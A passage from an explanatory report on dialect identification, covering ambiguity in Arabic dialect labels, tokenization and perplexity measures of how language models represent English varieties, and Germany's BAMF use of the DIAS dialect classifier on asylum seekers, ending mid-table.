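where *P*ₙ is the percentage of sentences valid in exactly *n* dialects. They first estimated this maximum from four collections of parallel translations by counting sentences with identical wording in more than one country. In the collection with the most countries, 15, these made up 9.6 percent of sentences, which puts the maximum at 93.9 percent. The true maximum is probably much lower, because two translators can choose different words for a sentence that speakers in both countries would accept.

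For seven of the 18 countries, a native speaker read the tweets that MarBERT had supposedly mislabeled as coming from that country and judged whether each was valid in their own dialect. The speakers accepted 325 of the 490 tweets, or 66 percent, as valid.

| Label | Supposed errors | Accepted by the native speaker | Recall before correction | Recall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 132 | 97 | 44% | 62% |
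| Egypt | 93 | 69 | 85% | 89% |
| Palestine | 85 | 59 | 43% | 57% |
| Lebanon | 79 | 41 | 69% | 74% |
| Syria | 47 | 37 | 31% | 42% |
| Algeria | 42 | 17 | 42% | 48% |
| Sudan | 12 | 5 | 68% | 68% |

When Keleg and Magdy counted the accepted answers as correct, the macro-averaged F-score for these seven dialects rose from 0.56 to 0.72. The gap between dialects shrank much less. Recall for Syria was 54 points below recall for Egypt before the correction and 47 points below after it. Ambiguous sentences therefore make the classifier seem less accurate than it is, but they account for only a small part of the gap between Syria and Egypt.

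The 66 percent figure is uncertain. Each dialect had a single judge, and a judge who over-identifies their own dialect would accept too many tweets, which would raise the figure. But Keleg and Magdy counted every "not sure" as a rejection, which lowers it.

### Later multi-label studies

The 2024 NADI contest changed its rules in response to this work, requiring entrants to predict every country in which a tweet would be valid (Abdul-Mageed, Keleg and colleagues, 2024, *NADI 2024*). Native speakers of each dialect judged whether someone from their own country could have written the tweet. One tweet from the United Arab Emirates was judged valid in Algeria, Palestine and Yemen. The best of three teams reached a macro-averaged F-score of 50.57 out of 100. Each training tweet was labelled with only one country, so the models had to predict several labels after training on single-label examples.

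Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025), in *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, added speakers from Jordan and Saudi Arabia, bringing the total to 33 annotators, three from each of 11 countries. They counted a tweet as valid in a country if most of its three annotators accepted it. Of 978 dialect tweets, 56 percent were valid in more than one of five large regions, such as the Levant and the Maghreb, and 12 percent were valid in all five. Even if all the other multi-region tweets were valid in only two regions, a classifier that must name a single region could reach at most about 69 percent accuracy, according to Keleg and Magdy's formula. Most of the annotators were young and university-educated, so older speakers might judge the tweets differently.

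A tweet's length narrows down the countries where it is valid less than its level of dialectness does. Dialectness is a rating of how far a tweet departs from Modern Standard Arabic, the shared written language of schools and newspapers. The number of countries where a tweet is valid had a correlation of −0.28 with its length and −0.52 with its dialectness. People who write close to the standard are therefore hard to place even when they write a lot.

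Ambiguity also harms training. Someone training a yes-or-no classifier for Egyptian Arabic on older data would use tweets labeled Egyptian as positive examples and all others as negative. Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification*, identify these negative examples as the main obstacle, since many would be acceptable Egyptian. The classifier learns to reject valid Egyptian sentences, and the harm is greatest for dialects that share the most with others. Mekky and colleagues used GPT-4o and a set of acceptability classifiers to add the missing labels.

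The problem is not limited to Arabic. Keleg and Magdy cite a French corpus in which identical sentences carry the labels of different countries.

### Clues that are not dialect

A classifier that relies on place names or topics will fail for speakers who do not mention them. For example, a model that identifies Irish writers by the word "hurling" will not identify someone who writes about cooking.

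Clues from place names can survive in a model built on grammar. One template in Dunn's full grammar matches "in north texas", "in downtown dallas" and "of southern california". The template describes a type of phrase, but Americans will use it more often because its typical examples are American places. Some of the full grammar's lead over the simple one could come from templates like this.

Dunn kept topics similar across countries and also repeatedly removed the most predictive constructions for each region, until a quarter of the grammar was gone. Accuracy declined gradually and stayed fairly high. If the model had depended on a few place-related templates, its accuracy would have collapsed in the first rounds. The test covered the seven world regions, so it is weaker evidence about neighboring countries or towns.

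A classifier can also fail because of how its builders collected the training text. Some Arabic datasets consist of tweets containing words from a list considered typical of a dialect. Keleg and colleagues checked two such lists against their 978 tweets. The Egyptian words in one list appeared in 60 tweets, of which 36 were valid Egyptian and only 21 were valid in Egypt alone. One listed word means "someone" in Egypt but "limit" in standard Arabic, so Tunisians and Algerians use it too. Across both lists, the words appeared in at most 15 percent of a region's valid tweets. A classifier trained on data collected this way learns little about speakers who don't use the listed words.

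Classifiers often score lower on text from a different collection than the one they were trained on. Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, report an F-score of 0.84 for MarBERT when both the training and test tweets came from the 2023 NADI contest. In Keleg and Magdy's study, MarBERT trained on the same contest's tweets labeled only 51 percent of a separate collection correctly. The training settings may have differed, but a drop this large suggests that the model learned something specific to the contest's tweets, perhaps their topics or authors.

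### How the model splits text

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into units, or tokens, from a fixed list. The tokenizer usually keeps common words whole and breaks rarer ones into pieces. For example, it might keep "nothing" whole but split "nuthin" into "nut" and "hin". Dialect spellings are rarer than standard ones, so they tend to break into more pieces, which could make dialect text harder for a model to process.

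Kanjirangat and colleagues tested whether this fragmentation predicts poor results. They measured it with tokenization parity, the number of tokens in a text divided by the number in its English translation. For mBERT's tokenizer, the ratio is 1.26 for German and 2.19 for Kannada, a language of southern India. They correlated these ratios with three models' scores on dialect identification, topic classification and finding the answer to a question in a passage. A negative correlation means that more fragmentation goes with worse results.

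| Model | Dialect identification | Topic classification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | +0.64 | −0.68 | −0.83 |
| mBERT | +0.48 | −0.61 | −0.94 |
| Llama-3.2 | −0.38 | −0.72 | −0.53 |

All three models tended to do worse on topics and questions when the tokenizer split words into more pieces. On dialect identification, Phi-3.5 and mBERT tended to do better with more splitting. Only Llama-3.2, which did badly on most of the dialect datasets, tended to do worse. Kanjirangat and colleagues suggest that splitting can help because dialects differ mostly in spelling and word endings. If the tokenizer turns an ending into a separate token, the model can use it as a clue without understanding the word.

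Information parity, a second measure, compares how well a model predicts an English text with how well it predicts the same text in another language. A higher value means the model handles the other language nearly as well as English. For Phi-3.5, higher information parity was also correlated with worse dialect identification (−0.41). A model that captures the shared meaning of two dialects well may be less sensitive to the differences between them.

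These correlations are weak evidence about dialect classifiers. The study has only five dialect datasets: Arabic, Swiss German, Indo-Aryan languages, French and Spanish. If each contributes one data point, chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as 0.64 about one time in four. The datasets also differ in difficulty, with 18 labels for Arabic and two for Spanish. The ratios compare whole languages, so they do not show whether Moroccan text breaks into more pieces than Egyptian text, or whether Moroccans get worse results because of it.

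When Llama-3.2's tokenizer has no token for an Arabic or Hindi character, it splits the character into bytes, so the resulting tokens no longer correspond to letters. The model's F-score on Arabic dialects was 0.26, compared with 0.54 for Phi-3.5 and 0.62 for mBERT. Speakers whose languages use the Latin alphabet are less exposed to this splitting.

### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can separate these causes with four tests. The table shows the result each cause should produce if it acts alone.

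| Cause | More training data | People given the same samples | Wrong labels | Native speakers' verdict on the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close varieties | Helps a little | Also struggle | Mostly the neighbor, in both directions | Accept some |
| Too little data | Helps a lot | Do better | Mostly common labels | Reject most |
| Incomplete labels | Does not help | Name several dialects | Any dialect that fits | Accept most |
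| Topic and name clues | Helps on similar text only | Do better | Places linked to the topic | Reject most |
| Text splitting | Helps a little | Do better | Differ between models | Reject most |

To test the effect of adding data, a researcher can retrain the classifier on growing amounts of text while keeping the test set fixed. Oh and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B on a task in which the model picks the reply that matches the user's dialect. Accuracy on one-turn conversations rose from 47 percent with 1.2 percent of the training data to 93 percent with 10 percent. Training on the generated conversations helped less on real language, where average accuracy in identifying six countries rose from 38.9 to 58.3 percent. Researchers also need to track precision because, if a variety's recall rises while its precision falls, the classifier may just be giving that label more often. Some gaps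 remain even with more data, as the rural disadvantage did in the geolocation experiment.

If skilled listeners or readers also fail on the same samples, the samples may not contain enough evidence. The choice of people matters. Keleg and Magdy note that Arabic speakers can sometimes recognize the broad region of an unfamiliar dialect but find it very hard to name the country. Even native speakers disagree about their own dialect. In one study they cite, two speakers from each of 15 countries judged whether tweets were valid in their dialect, and their average agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier cannot be expected to agree with the labels much better than native speakers agree with each other.

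To see whether a classifier confuses two varieties more often in one direction, researchers should compare error rates, because raw counts depend on the size of each group. In the invented confusion matrix from the first section, the classifier labeled 30 C samples as A and 5 A samples as C, which is 60 percent of C's samples but less than 1 percent of A's. Retraining on equal numbers of samples from each variety then helps to separate two causes. If the errors become balanced, unequal data caused the imbalance. If most errors still go in one direction, the smaller variety may have taken on features of the larger one.

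Several native speakers of each dialect should judge every test sample, including those the classifier got right. Keleg and Magdy checked only the errors, and say that properly estimating the maximum accuracy requires checking all the samples. The later 33-annotator study did this for different tweets, and found that only 11 of 978 were valid in Yemen and in none of the other four regions. MarBERT's 25 percent recall for Yemen, the lowest score in Keleg and Magdy's experiment, may therefore be due in large part to tweets that people in other countries could equally have written.

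## Does uneven accuracy mean a model does not represent all speakers equally?

Dunn and Wong's city results support the claim that a classifier models a country's English better in some places than in others. The researchers draw a broader conclusion, that even the best dialect models fail to represent all speakers of a dialect equally. Accuracy scores can't show whether people in places where accuracy is lower are missing from the training data, or whether they get worse results from a product.

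### The argument in steps

1. Anyone who builds a model of New Zealand English offers it as a description of how people in New Zealand write.
2. Different places in New Zealand have different populations.
3. A classifier's accuracy in a place measures how well the description fits the people there.
4. Accuracy differs between places by more than chance would produce.
5. So the model describes some New Zealanders better than others.

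The answer depends largely on who counts as a speaker of the variety. Dunn defines American English as whatever English people use in the United States and does not try to exclude anyone. In Dunn's example, an IT specialist from India who lives in Kansas counts as much as a farmer raised there. On this definition, a model that fits only the farmer describes American English incompletely. A linguist who counted only people raised in the country would say that the specialist speaks another variety, so a model of American English need not fit the specialist's speech.

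There is good evidence that accuracy differs by more than chance. Dunn and Wong reasoned that a classifier should be about equally accurate across a country with one dominant grammar, but the geographic pattern in their city results held in every country even after they adjusted for small samples.

The weakest link is the assumption that accuracy measures how well a description fits.

### Three meanings of "represent"

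A model can represent people in the sense that its training data include them, that it describes their language correctly, or that products built on it serve them well. One of these can be true without the others.

Having a city's text in the training data does not guarantee that a model will describe its dialect well. Every city that Dunn and Wong tested had supplied training text, including the Canadian city with 7 percent accuracy. That city's share of the text may have been too small to matter.

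Accuracy most directly reflects whether a model describes a variety correctly. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, argue that language models are inherently models of particular varieties, so builders should choose training text that accurately represents the variety they mean to model. Low accuracy in Southland, for example, would be one sign that a classifier's "New Zealand English" is mostly the English of Auckland and Wellington.

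How well a model serves speakers has to be tested directly, because a chatbot might answer a Southland farmer's questions well without identifying where the farmer lives. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) starts from questions that language models answered correctly in standard American English. When the same yes-or-no questions about a passage had features of Indian English, the models got 6 to 13 percent of them wrong, and with features of Singaporean English they got 8 to 17 percent wrong. Indian English is among the varieties that Dunn's classifier recognizes best, so models can serve speakers of a variety poorly even when it is easy to recognize. The percentages probably overstate the loss somewhat, because models that start with a perfect score can only get worse.

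### Resembling the neighbors

People in a Canadian town may write much as Americans do. A classifier's low accuracy there would then reflect a real similarity between the two varieties.

This weakens the argument but does not defeat it. The model's description of Canadian English still does not fit these Canadians, and it would mislead someone who relied on it to learn how they write. But the model does describe their English well, under the label "American". They are worse off only if someone needs the model to separate Canadian from American English correctly.

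The scores behind the labels could show whether this happened. Suppose a sample from a New Zealand town scores 1.2 for Australia and 1.1 for New Zealand. It fits both descriptions, and the classifier narrowly picks the wrong one. Another sample scores −0.8 for Australia, −0.9 for New Zealand and lower for every other variety. It fits none of the descriptions, and the classifier picks the least bad. Accuracy counts both as the same error, a New Zealand sample mislabeled Australian, but only the second shows that the model has no adequate description of the writer's English.

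A model can also classify a variety accurately while describing it poorly, because a sample only has to fit its own label better than the others. Dunn checked this by counting how often the constructions in the English grammar occurred in each country's samples. All samples had the same length, so a higher count means that the grammar covers more of what people wrote. The counts were significantly higher for inner-circle countries than for outer-circle ones, both on web pages (p = 0.001) and on Twitter (p = 0.0004). The grammar therefore described Americans and Britons better, even though the classifier built on it recognized Indians and Filipinos better. Dunn had derived the grammar mostly from web text, in which inner-circle writers probably dominate.

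### Harmless errors, privacy and impossible equality

A wrong label often does the speaker no harm. If a linguist's program labels a tweet from Dunedin as Australian, the writer loses nothing. Being hard to classify can even be an advantage, since a program that can't tell where an anonymous critic comes from can't help anyone find them.

These points concern how well a classifier serves speakers, and they don't settle whether it describes their varieties accurately. A map of New Zealand English that omits the forms used in Northland is a worse map even if nobody in Northland minds. The protection that low accuracy gives speakers is also unreliable. When a classifier with a fixed list of labels fails, it outputs the wrong place rather than "unknown", so an investigator who trusts it may suspect the wrong person. Speakers also don't choose this protection, and they lose it if someone retrains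 the model on more text from their town.

Equal accuracy may also be impossible without lowering accuracy for some speakers, since some samples fit several labels. If the best possible accuracy is 95 percent in one town and 70 percent in another, the only way to make them equal is to do worse in the first town, which helps nobody in the second.

A fairer test compares the classifier's accuracy in each town with the highest accuracy possible there. Suppose it reaches 90 percent in the first town, where the limit is 95, and 68 percent in the second, where the limit is 70. Although its accuracy is 22 points lower in the second town, it is 2 points below the limit there and 5 points below it in the first, so by this standard it serves the second town slightly better. Dunn and Wong did not estimate such limits for their cities, so it is unclear how much of the unevenness a better model could remove.

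### Measuring fit with perplexity

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring how well a model predicts people's writing, without asking it to tell varieties apart. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, did this with two families of language models. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity summarizes how well it did over *N* tokens:

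perplexity = exp[ −(1/*N*) × Σᵢ ln *p*(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) ]

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token was, on average, the same as for a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the model fits the text better.

The test texts were English tweets from the areas around 927 airports, combined into samples in the same way as in Dunn's classification study of 16 countries. Because every sample is built around the same 250 common words, a model that served all English-speaking populations equally should predict all the samples about equally well. The 86,186 samples came from 130 countries, and 64 percent were from outside North America and Western Europe.

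Dunn and colleagues ran the samples through three sizes of OPT, which Facebook trained on English, and three sizes of BLOOM, which the BigScience project trained on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The largest version of each has about 3 billion parameters. They standardized each model's perplexities so that 0 is the average over all samples and 1 is one standard deviation worse than average. The table shows the results next to the F-scores of Dunn's two Twitter classifiers.

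| Country | Perplexity, OPT 2.7B | Perplexity, BLOOM 3B | Classifier F-score, 1,000 words | Classifier F-score, 3,910 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Canada | −0.79 | −0.86 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Ireland | −0.61 | −0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| New Zealand | −0.20 | −0.46 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
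| Pakistan | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| South Africa | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Kenya | 0.21 | 0.56 | – | 0.98 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Bangladesh | 0.39 | 0.45 | – | 0.93 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Both models predicted tweets from the United States and the United Kingdom well and tweets from South and Southeast Asia badly. Dunn and colleagues found that most of the 100 cities with the lowest perplexity were in North America, while most of the 100 with the highest were in India and Southeast Asia.

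The pattern hardly depended on the model. Perplexities from the three sizes of OPT correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 with each other, and those from OPT and BLOOM correlated at more than 0.8, except for the smallest BLOOM model. The researchers also split the samples from the 153 places with enough data into two periods and tested whether perplexity differed between them. It did in five places for OPT and four for BLOOM, fewer than the seven or eight expected by chance at the usual significance threshold.

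Dunn and colleagues could not fully explain the skew. None of a country's population, its income per person or international air travel at each airport predicted how well the models fit. The status of English explains part of the skew, since inner-circle countries fit best, but English tweets from China fit both models better than those from India or Malaysia. BLOOM fit tweets from Argentina, Spain and Mongolia better than Australian ones. English tweets from such countries may come from an unusual group, such as expatriates and people with an international education.

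### Where the two rankings differ

With 1,000-word samples, the classifier tends to have higher F-scores for countries whose writing the language models predict worse. Over the 12 countries with both figures, the rank correlation between perplexity and F-score is 0.78 for OPT and 0.82 for BLOOM. If high F-scores and low perplexity were both signs of good representation, the correlation should be negative. With 3,910-word samples, the correlation over 14 countries is close to zero.

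The two measures can give different results. For example, suppose speakers of A choose one form of a phrase 90 percent of the time and another form 10 percent of the time, and 90 percent of a model's training text comes from A and the rest from B. The table shows the results for speakers of B if they mostly use the second form and if they write almost like speakers of A.

| How often speakers of B use the second form | Model's perplexity on B | Recall of B, from one phrase |
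|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.8 | 90% |
| 20% | 1.7 | 20% |

The recall figures assume a classifier that gives both varieties equal weight. The closer variety B is to variety A, the better the model predicts B and the harder B is to recognize. Canadian English is roughly such a close variety relative to American English, while Malaysian English is more distant, so it is easier to recognize but the model predicts it less well.

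Perplexity has a weakness of its own, because it mixes two things:

ln(perplexity) = how unpredictable the speakers' own language is + how far it is from the model's

A model can score badly on a group's text because the text is hard to predict or because the model represents the group poorly. Malaysian tweets could score badly partly because their writers vary more or mix in Malay words. Dunn and colleagues also point out that a bad score may reflect poor handling of local names and places rather than of local grammar.

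Among the six inner-circle countries, the two measures largely agree. OPT ranks them in the order United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand. The 3,910-word classifier and Dunn and Wong's city averages give nearly the same order, but the 1,000-word scores do not. New Zealand comes last in all three matching lists, so it is a better-supported case of weak representation than Canada, which has a low Twitter score but an excellent fit. Even so, both models predict New Zealand tweets better than they predict the average sample.

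Accuracy and perplexity also follow different patterns within countries. Dunn and Wong's classifier was far more accurate in some Australian cities than in others, but average perplexity varied little across Australian places, with a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 1.29 in India and 1.96 in Indonesia. Low accuracy in an Australian town may therefore mean that its residents write English that is less distinctively Australian but that a language model handles well. The comparison is rough because the perplexity figure covers only 15 Australian airports, while the classifier covered 98 cities, many of them small.

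Someone deciding which speakers need more training data might choose those in Canada and Australia based on classifier accuracy, but would choose those in Malaysia, India and the Philippines based on perplexity.

### Good fit without good service

A model can fit a dialect better without understanding it much better. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, gave language models extra training on 30 million tokens of Québec French, then asked them to pick the right meaning, out of ten, for each of 4,633 regional expressions. These are the results for CroissantLLM, a small model with 1.35 billion parameters.

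| Extra training text | Perplexity on Québec French | Score on Québec expressions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.24 | 27.5 |
| All genres | 15.91 | 33.7 |
| All genres except literature | 10.46 | 28.3 |
| Formal writing only | 15.63 | 35.7 |
| Forums, social media and speech only | 23.19 | 28.2 |

The model trained without literature had by far the best fit but scored hardly higher than the original model on understanding the expressions. Khan and colleagues think the expressions come from literary works, which have an older and richer vocabulary. Training on formal writing alone raised the score on expressions most, but lowered the score on a standard French reading test from 56.2 to 37.7.

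The ranking of varieties changes again when researchers test how well models answer questions. *Trans-EnV* (2025) evaluates language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on many varieties of English. Irish English was among the varieties with lower scores, and Australian English was among those with higher scores. By contrast, OPT and BLOOM had predicted Irish tweets better than Australian ones, and Dunn's Twitter classifier had recognized Irish tweets more often.

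### Evidence from newer models

OPT and BLOOM date from 2022 and are small by current standards. Nobody appears to have repeated the test of 927 places on newer models, so it is unknown whether the skew toward North America and Britain has shrunk, though several studies cover parts of the question.

The closest study is Nayeem and Rafiei's *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026). They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in one regional form, such as a British or American spelling, and compared how well ten models from the Gemma, Ministral, Llama, StableLM and Falcon3 families predicted each version. All ten predicted the British version less well, even when both versions had the same number of tokens. This was true even of StableLM, which has a British developer. In each family, the gap was larger in the model that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a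 raw model into an assistant.

This is consistent with the good fit for the United Kingdom in the earlier study. British and American tweets share most of their words, so a small penalty on "colour" barely changes the average. Nayeem and Rafiei also studied isolated forms in two standard varieties, so their results do not show how well the models fit writers in Glasgow or Lagos.

Nayeem and Rafiei also found that in six large collections of training text, American spellings made up 73 to 87 percent of the cases where the two standards differ, and American vocabulary 61 to 75 percent. The remaining share covers writers in many countries, because schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand inherited British conventions. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked ten models for answers in British English, their classifier still judged 30 to 70 percent of the answers American, depending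 on the model and the type of question.

*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) reports how well a small Qwen2.5 model predicted 2,400 sentences rewritten in regional dialects. On average, the dialect versions had about twice the perplexity of the standard versions, although they were almost equally long. For one dialect group, perplexity was slightly lower than for the standard. According to the study, a larger shift in perplexity need not mean a larger drop in task performance.

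*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten language models on regional vocabulary. Spain generally had the highest scores, although Dunn's classifiers had recognized its Spanish only about as well as the average variety. Scores were higher for countries with more digital text on yes-or-no questions, and for countries whose vocabulary is closer to Spain's on multiple-choice questions. Dunn and colleagues had found no such link with population or wealth, but the amount of text from a country is a more direct measure of what a model could have learned. The Spanish study treats each country as uniform, so it can't show whether the models know the words of Mexico City better than those of rural Oaxaca.

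## What happens when a dialect classifier is used on asylum seekers?

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used a dialect classifier called DIAS (*Dialektidentifizierungsassistent*) in asylum cases since 2017. Officials use its results to check whether applicants without papers come from where they say they do, so a wrong label can do serious harm.

Juliane Beck's *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes Germany as the only country actively using dialect classifiers on asylum seekers. Human language analysis is more common. Switzerland and seven EU countries, including Germany, have had analysts assess applicants' speech for years, according to Manzotti's *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin* (2024).

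### How the test works

BAMF's internal instruction *Identitätsfeststellung* (2024) allows staff to request a speech sample from applicants aged 14 or older if they have no valid identity document or if staff doubt their papers or account. BAMF does not test people recorded in the European visa database as having received a visa, because it considers their identity and nationality settled.

The test normally takes place when someone files their asylum application, before the interview in which they explain why they need protection. According to BAMF's staff tutorial *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), the employee enters the applicant's file number and the system rings an office telephone. The applicant speaks into the receiver for at least two minutes, usually describing a picture in their native language. The program checks that the recording contains enough speech and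 not too much noise, and the employee should repeat a poor recording. The report then goes into the applicant's file.

DIAS runs on Nuance Speech Suite, a commercial product, and compares the recording with a statistical model of each dialect. It uses syntax, the frequencies of different speech sounds, and a numerical summary of how the voice sounds. Most of the training recordings came from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. BAMF bought others from the crowdwork company Clickworker and added its own anonymized Arabic samples.

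The report lists percentages, such as 85 percent Gulf Arabic, 10 percent Levantine and 5 percent Maghrebi. These figures are not the probability that the applicant comes from a particular country. Levantine Arabic is spoken in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so even a correct label does not distinguish a Syrian from a Jordanian.

DIAS has models for five groups of Arabic dialects: Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf. At the end of July 2022 BAMF added Dari and Farsi, the forms of Persian spoken in Afghanistan and Iran, and Pashto, another major language of Afghanistan. It stopped testing for Pashto in April 2023. For speech that fits none of its models, DIAS can return "other language" or "other dialect".

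### How often BAMF uses it, and at what cost

Most official figures come from written answers that the federal government (Bundesregierung) gave to members of parliament. The main ones are *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2022) and *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2023). *Registration of the asylum application* (Riemer, Rau and Schalast, 2026) gives the figures for 2024.

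| Period | Tests | Reports that did not support the applicant's account |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,923 | 21% |
| 2021 | 15,052 | 22% |
| 2022 | 29,632 | 22% |
| January to June 2023 | 22,947 | 19% |
| January to June 2024 | 2,431 | 9% |

Almost three-quarters of the 2022 tests fell in the second half of the year, when BAMF began testing speakers of Dari, Farsi and Pashto. The roughly 90 percent drop in tests in 2024 is harder to explain, because first-time asylum applications fell by only 30 percent that year. Staff record the outcomes by hand, and the government warns that the data have limited reliability.

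Riemer and colleagues describe the 2024 result as an improvement in accuracy, but agreement with applicants' accounts doesn't by itself show accuracy. A program that agreed with every applicant would support 100 percent of accounts without recognizing any dialect.

DIAS cost €170,715 in 2017 and between €820,000 and €1.04 million a year from 2018 to 2021. The 2021 cost was about €55 per test.

### The official recognition rate

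The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Akzenterkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2017) gives an error rate of about 20 percent. In 2022 the government reported a recognition rate of about 85 percent for Arabic dialects, and in 2023 about 87 percent. More recently BAMF has given the figure as "up to 85 percent". The 2022 rate was 73.07 percent for the two Persian models and 77.7 percent for Pashto.

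Since 2022, the government has answered questions about DIAS's errors by stating that no "error rate" exists, because the results are only an indication of origin. However, if DIAS recognizes 87 percent of the Arabic test recordings correctly, it fails on the other 13 percent.

Members of parliament asked in 2022 for error rates by dialect and year. The German government gave one combined figure for all five Arabic dialects, and did the same in its 2023 answer. None of the three answers gives an error rate for an individual Arabic dialect, so they lack the breakdown by group that a disaggregated evaluation requires.

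The combined rate may hide large differences between dialects, because the training data are uneven. In 2022, BAMF had 6,680 recordings of Levantine Arabic, about half of its Arabic total, but only 1,158 of Iraqi. It had 5,404 of Pashto and 614 of Dari.

An outside evaluation might settle the question, but its results have not been published. In 2017 the government planned for scientists to accompany the project in 2018. When a researcher asked for the results four years later, BAMF (2022) replied that an evaluation was still planned. The Technical University of Applied Sciences in Nuremberg carried one out in 2024. In June 2026, according to the Verfassungsblog article, its white paper was still unpublished and had no publication date.

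At a BAMF event in June 2024, Tobias Bocklet of TH Nürnberg said that DIAS assigned 86 percent of dialects correctly, compared with nearly 77 percent for human experts (Mrkaja, 2025, *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*). If that result holds up, it is the best argument for the software. Without the white paper, outsiders can't check which dialects the test covered or whether the experts heard the same short recordings. When BAMF orders an expert analysis in a real case, however, the expert receives a new recording of about 30 minutes.

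### Contradictions by nationality

The government has published one breakdown that bears on unequal treatment. It shows how often reports failed to support applicants of each nationality.

| Claimed nationality | 2021 | January to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Algeria | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Tunisia | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Iraq | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| Syria | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Egypt | 33.3% | 40.6% |
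| Sudan | 46.2% | 70.6% |
| Yemen | 8.7% | 72.2% |

Some applicants do misstate their origin, so these percentages are upper limits on how often DIAS wrongly contradicted a claim, not error rates. It wrongly contradicted at most 3 percent of people who claimed to be Moroccan and at most 29 percent of those who claimed to be Syrian. Some of the 29 percent probably did come from elsewhere, because Syrians were much more likely to receive protection than Moroccans, which gave people more reason to claim to be Syrian.

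The rates for Yemen and Sudan may be based on very few people. A rate of 72.2 percent could be 13 cases out of 18, and 70.6 percent could be 12 out of 17. With samples that small, the standard error would be about 11 points, so chance could explain part of the jump in the Yemeni rate, but hardly all of the gap with Morocco's 3 percent. BAMF had retrained its Arabic models in 2021, and the people applying may also have changed, but the government gave no explanation.

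Neither Yemen nor Sudan has its own dialect model. Critics cited by Riemer and colleagues argue that DIAS performs poorly for countries with many local varieties, such as these. BAMF replies that it tests only people who speak one of the five major Arabic dialects. Yet in the first half of 2022, Yemenis accounted for 2.4 percent of tests (about 190 people) and Sudanese for 1.1 percent (about 90). If BAMF counts their speech as Gulf or Egyptian Arabic, whether a report is correct depends on BAMF's choice of labels, which many of these speakers might not recognize.

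### Who is likely to be misread

Dialect overlap matters most when it crosses a national border. A BAMF official gave the sociologist Stephan Scheel the example of Daraa, a Syrian city near Jordan. People on both sides of the border speak a similar dialect, so speech can't show whether someone comes from Daraa. At the time, Syrians received refugee status while Germany treated Jordan as a safe country, so which country an applicant came from could decide the case.

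Speakers of minority dialects are also at risk, because the models may have been trained on little of their speech. People who picked up local words and pronunciation during years in other countries on the way to Germany are at risk too. A Sudanese applicant who grew up in Cairo might truthfully claim to be Sudanese but sound Egyptian. BAMF says it does not usually test people with speech impairments such as a stutter, but Beck thinks some are probably tested anyway.

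Staff use DIAS when someone's origin is unclear, so they can't easily exempt people with mixed backgrounds. Someone with a passport and an unmistakable Damascus accent is unlikely to be tested. The people tested typically have no papers and a mixed accent, so they may be harder to classify than the people in BAMF's evaluation recordings. If so, the official recognition rate overstates how well the system works in practice.

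The linguist Mark Liberman, who directs the consortium that supplied most of the training data, has doubts about the Afghan languages too. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*, Liberman calls drawing sharp lines between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless", but adds that Persian languages are not his specialty. The objection is stronger for Dari and Farsi than for Pashto, because Dari and Farsi are both forms of Persian and Pashto is a separate language. The recognition rates are consistent with this, at 73 percent for the two Persian models and 78 percent for Pashto.

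Nicolas Chevreux, who advises mostly Afghan asylum seekers for the welfare organization AWO, told Mrkaja that even Vietnamese had appeared in some reports. This is probably because Vietnamese is one of 19 background languages that DIAS uses to help tell its main languages apart. Mrkaja's article does not include the percentages, which matter because a score of 2 percent for Vietnamese would be odd but harmless, while 60 percent would be a gross error.

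### Most contradictions could fall on truthful people

Even a fairly accurate test can be wrong in most of the cases it flags. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people take the test and 900 of them tell the truth about their origin. If DIAS wrongly flags 15 percent of the truthful applicants and correctly flags 85 of the other 100, it flags 220 people, 135 of whom told the truth.

| | Report contradicts the applicant | Report supports the applicant | Total |
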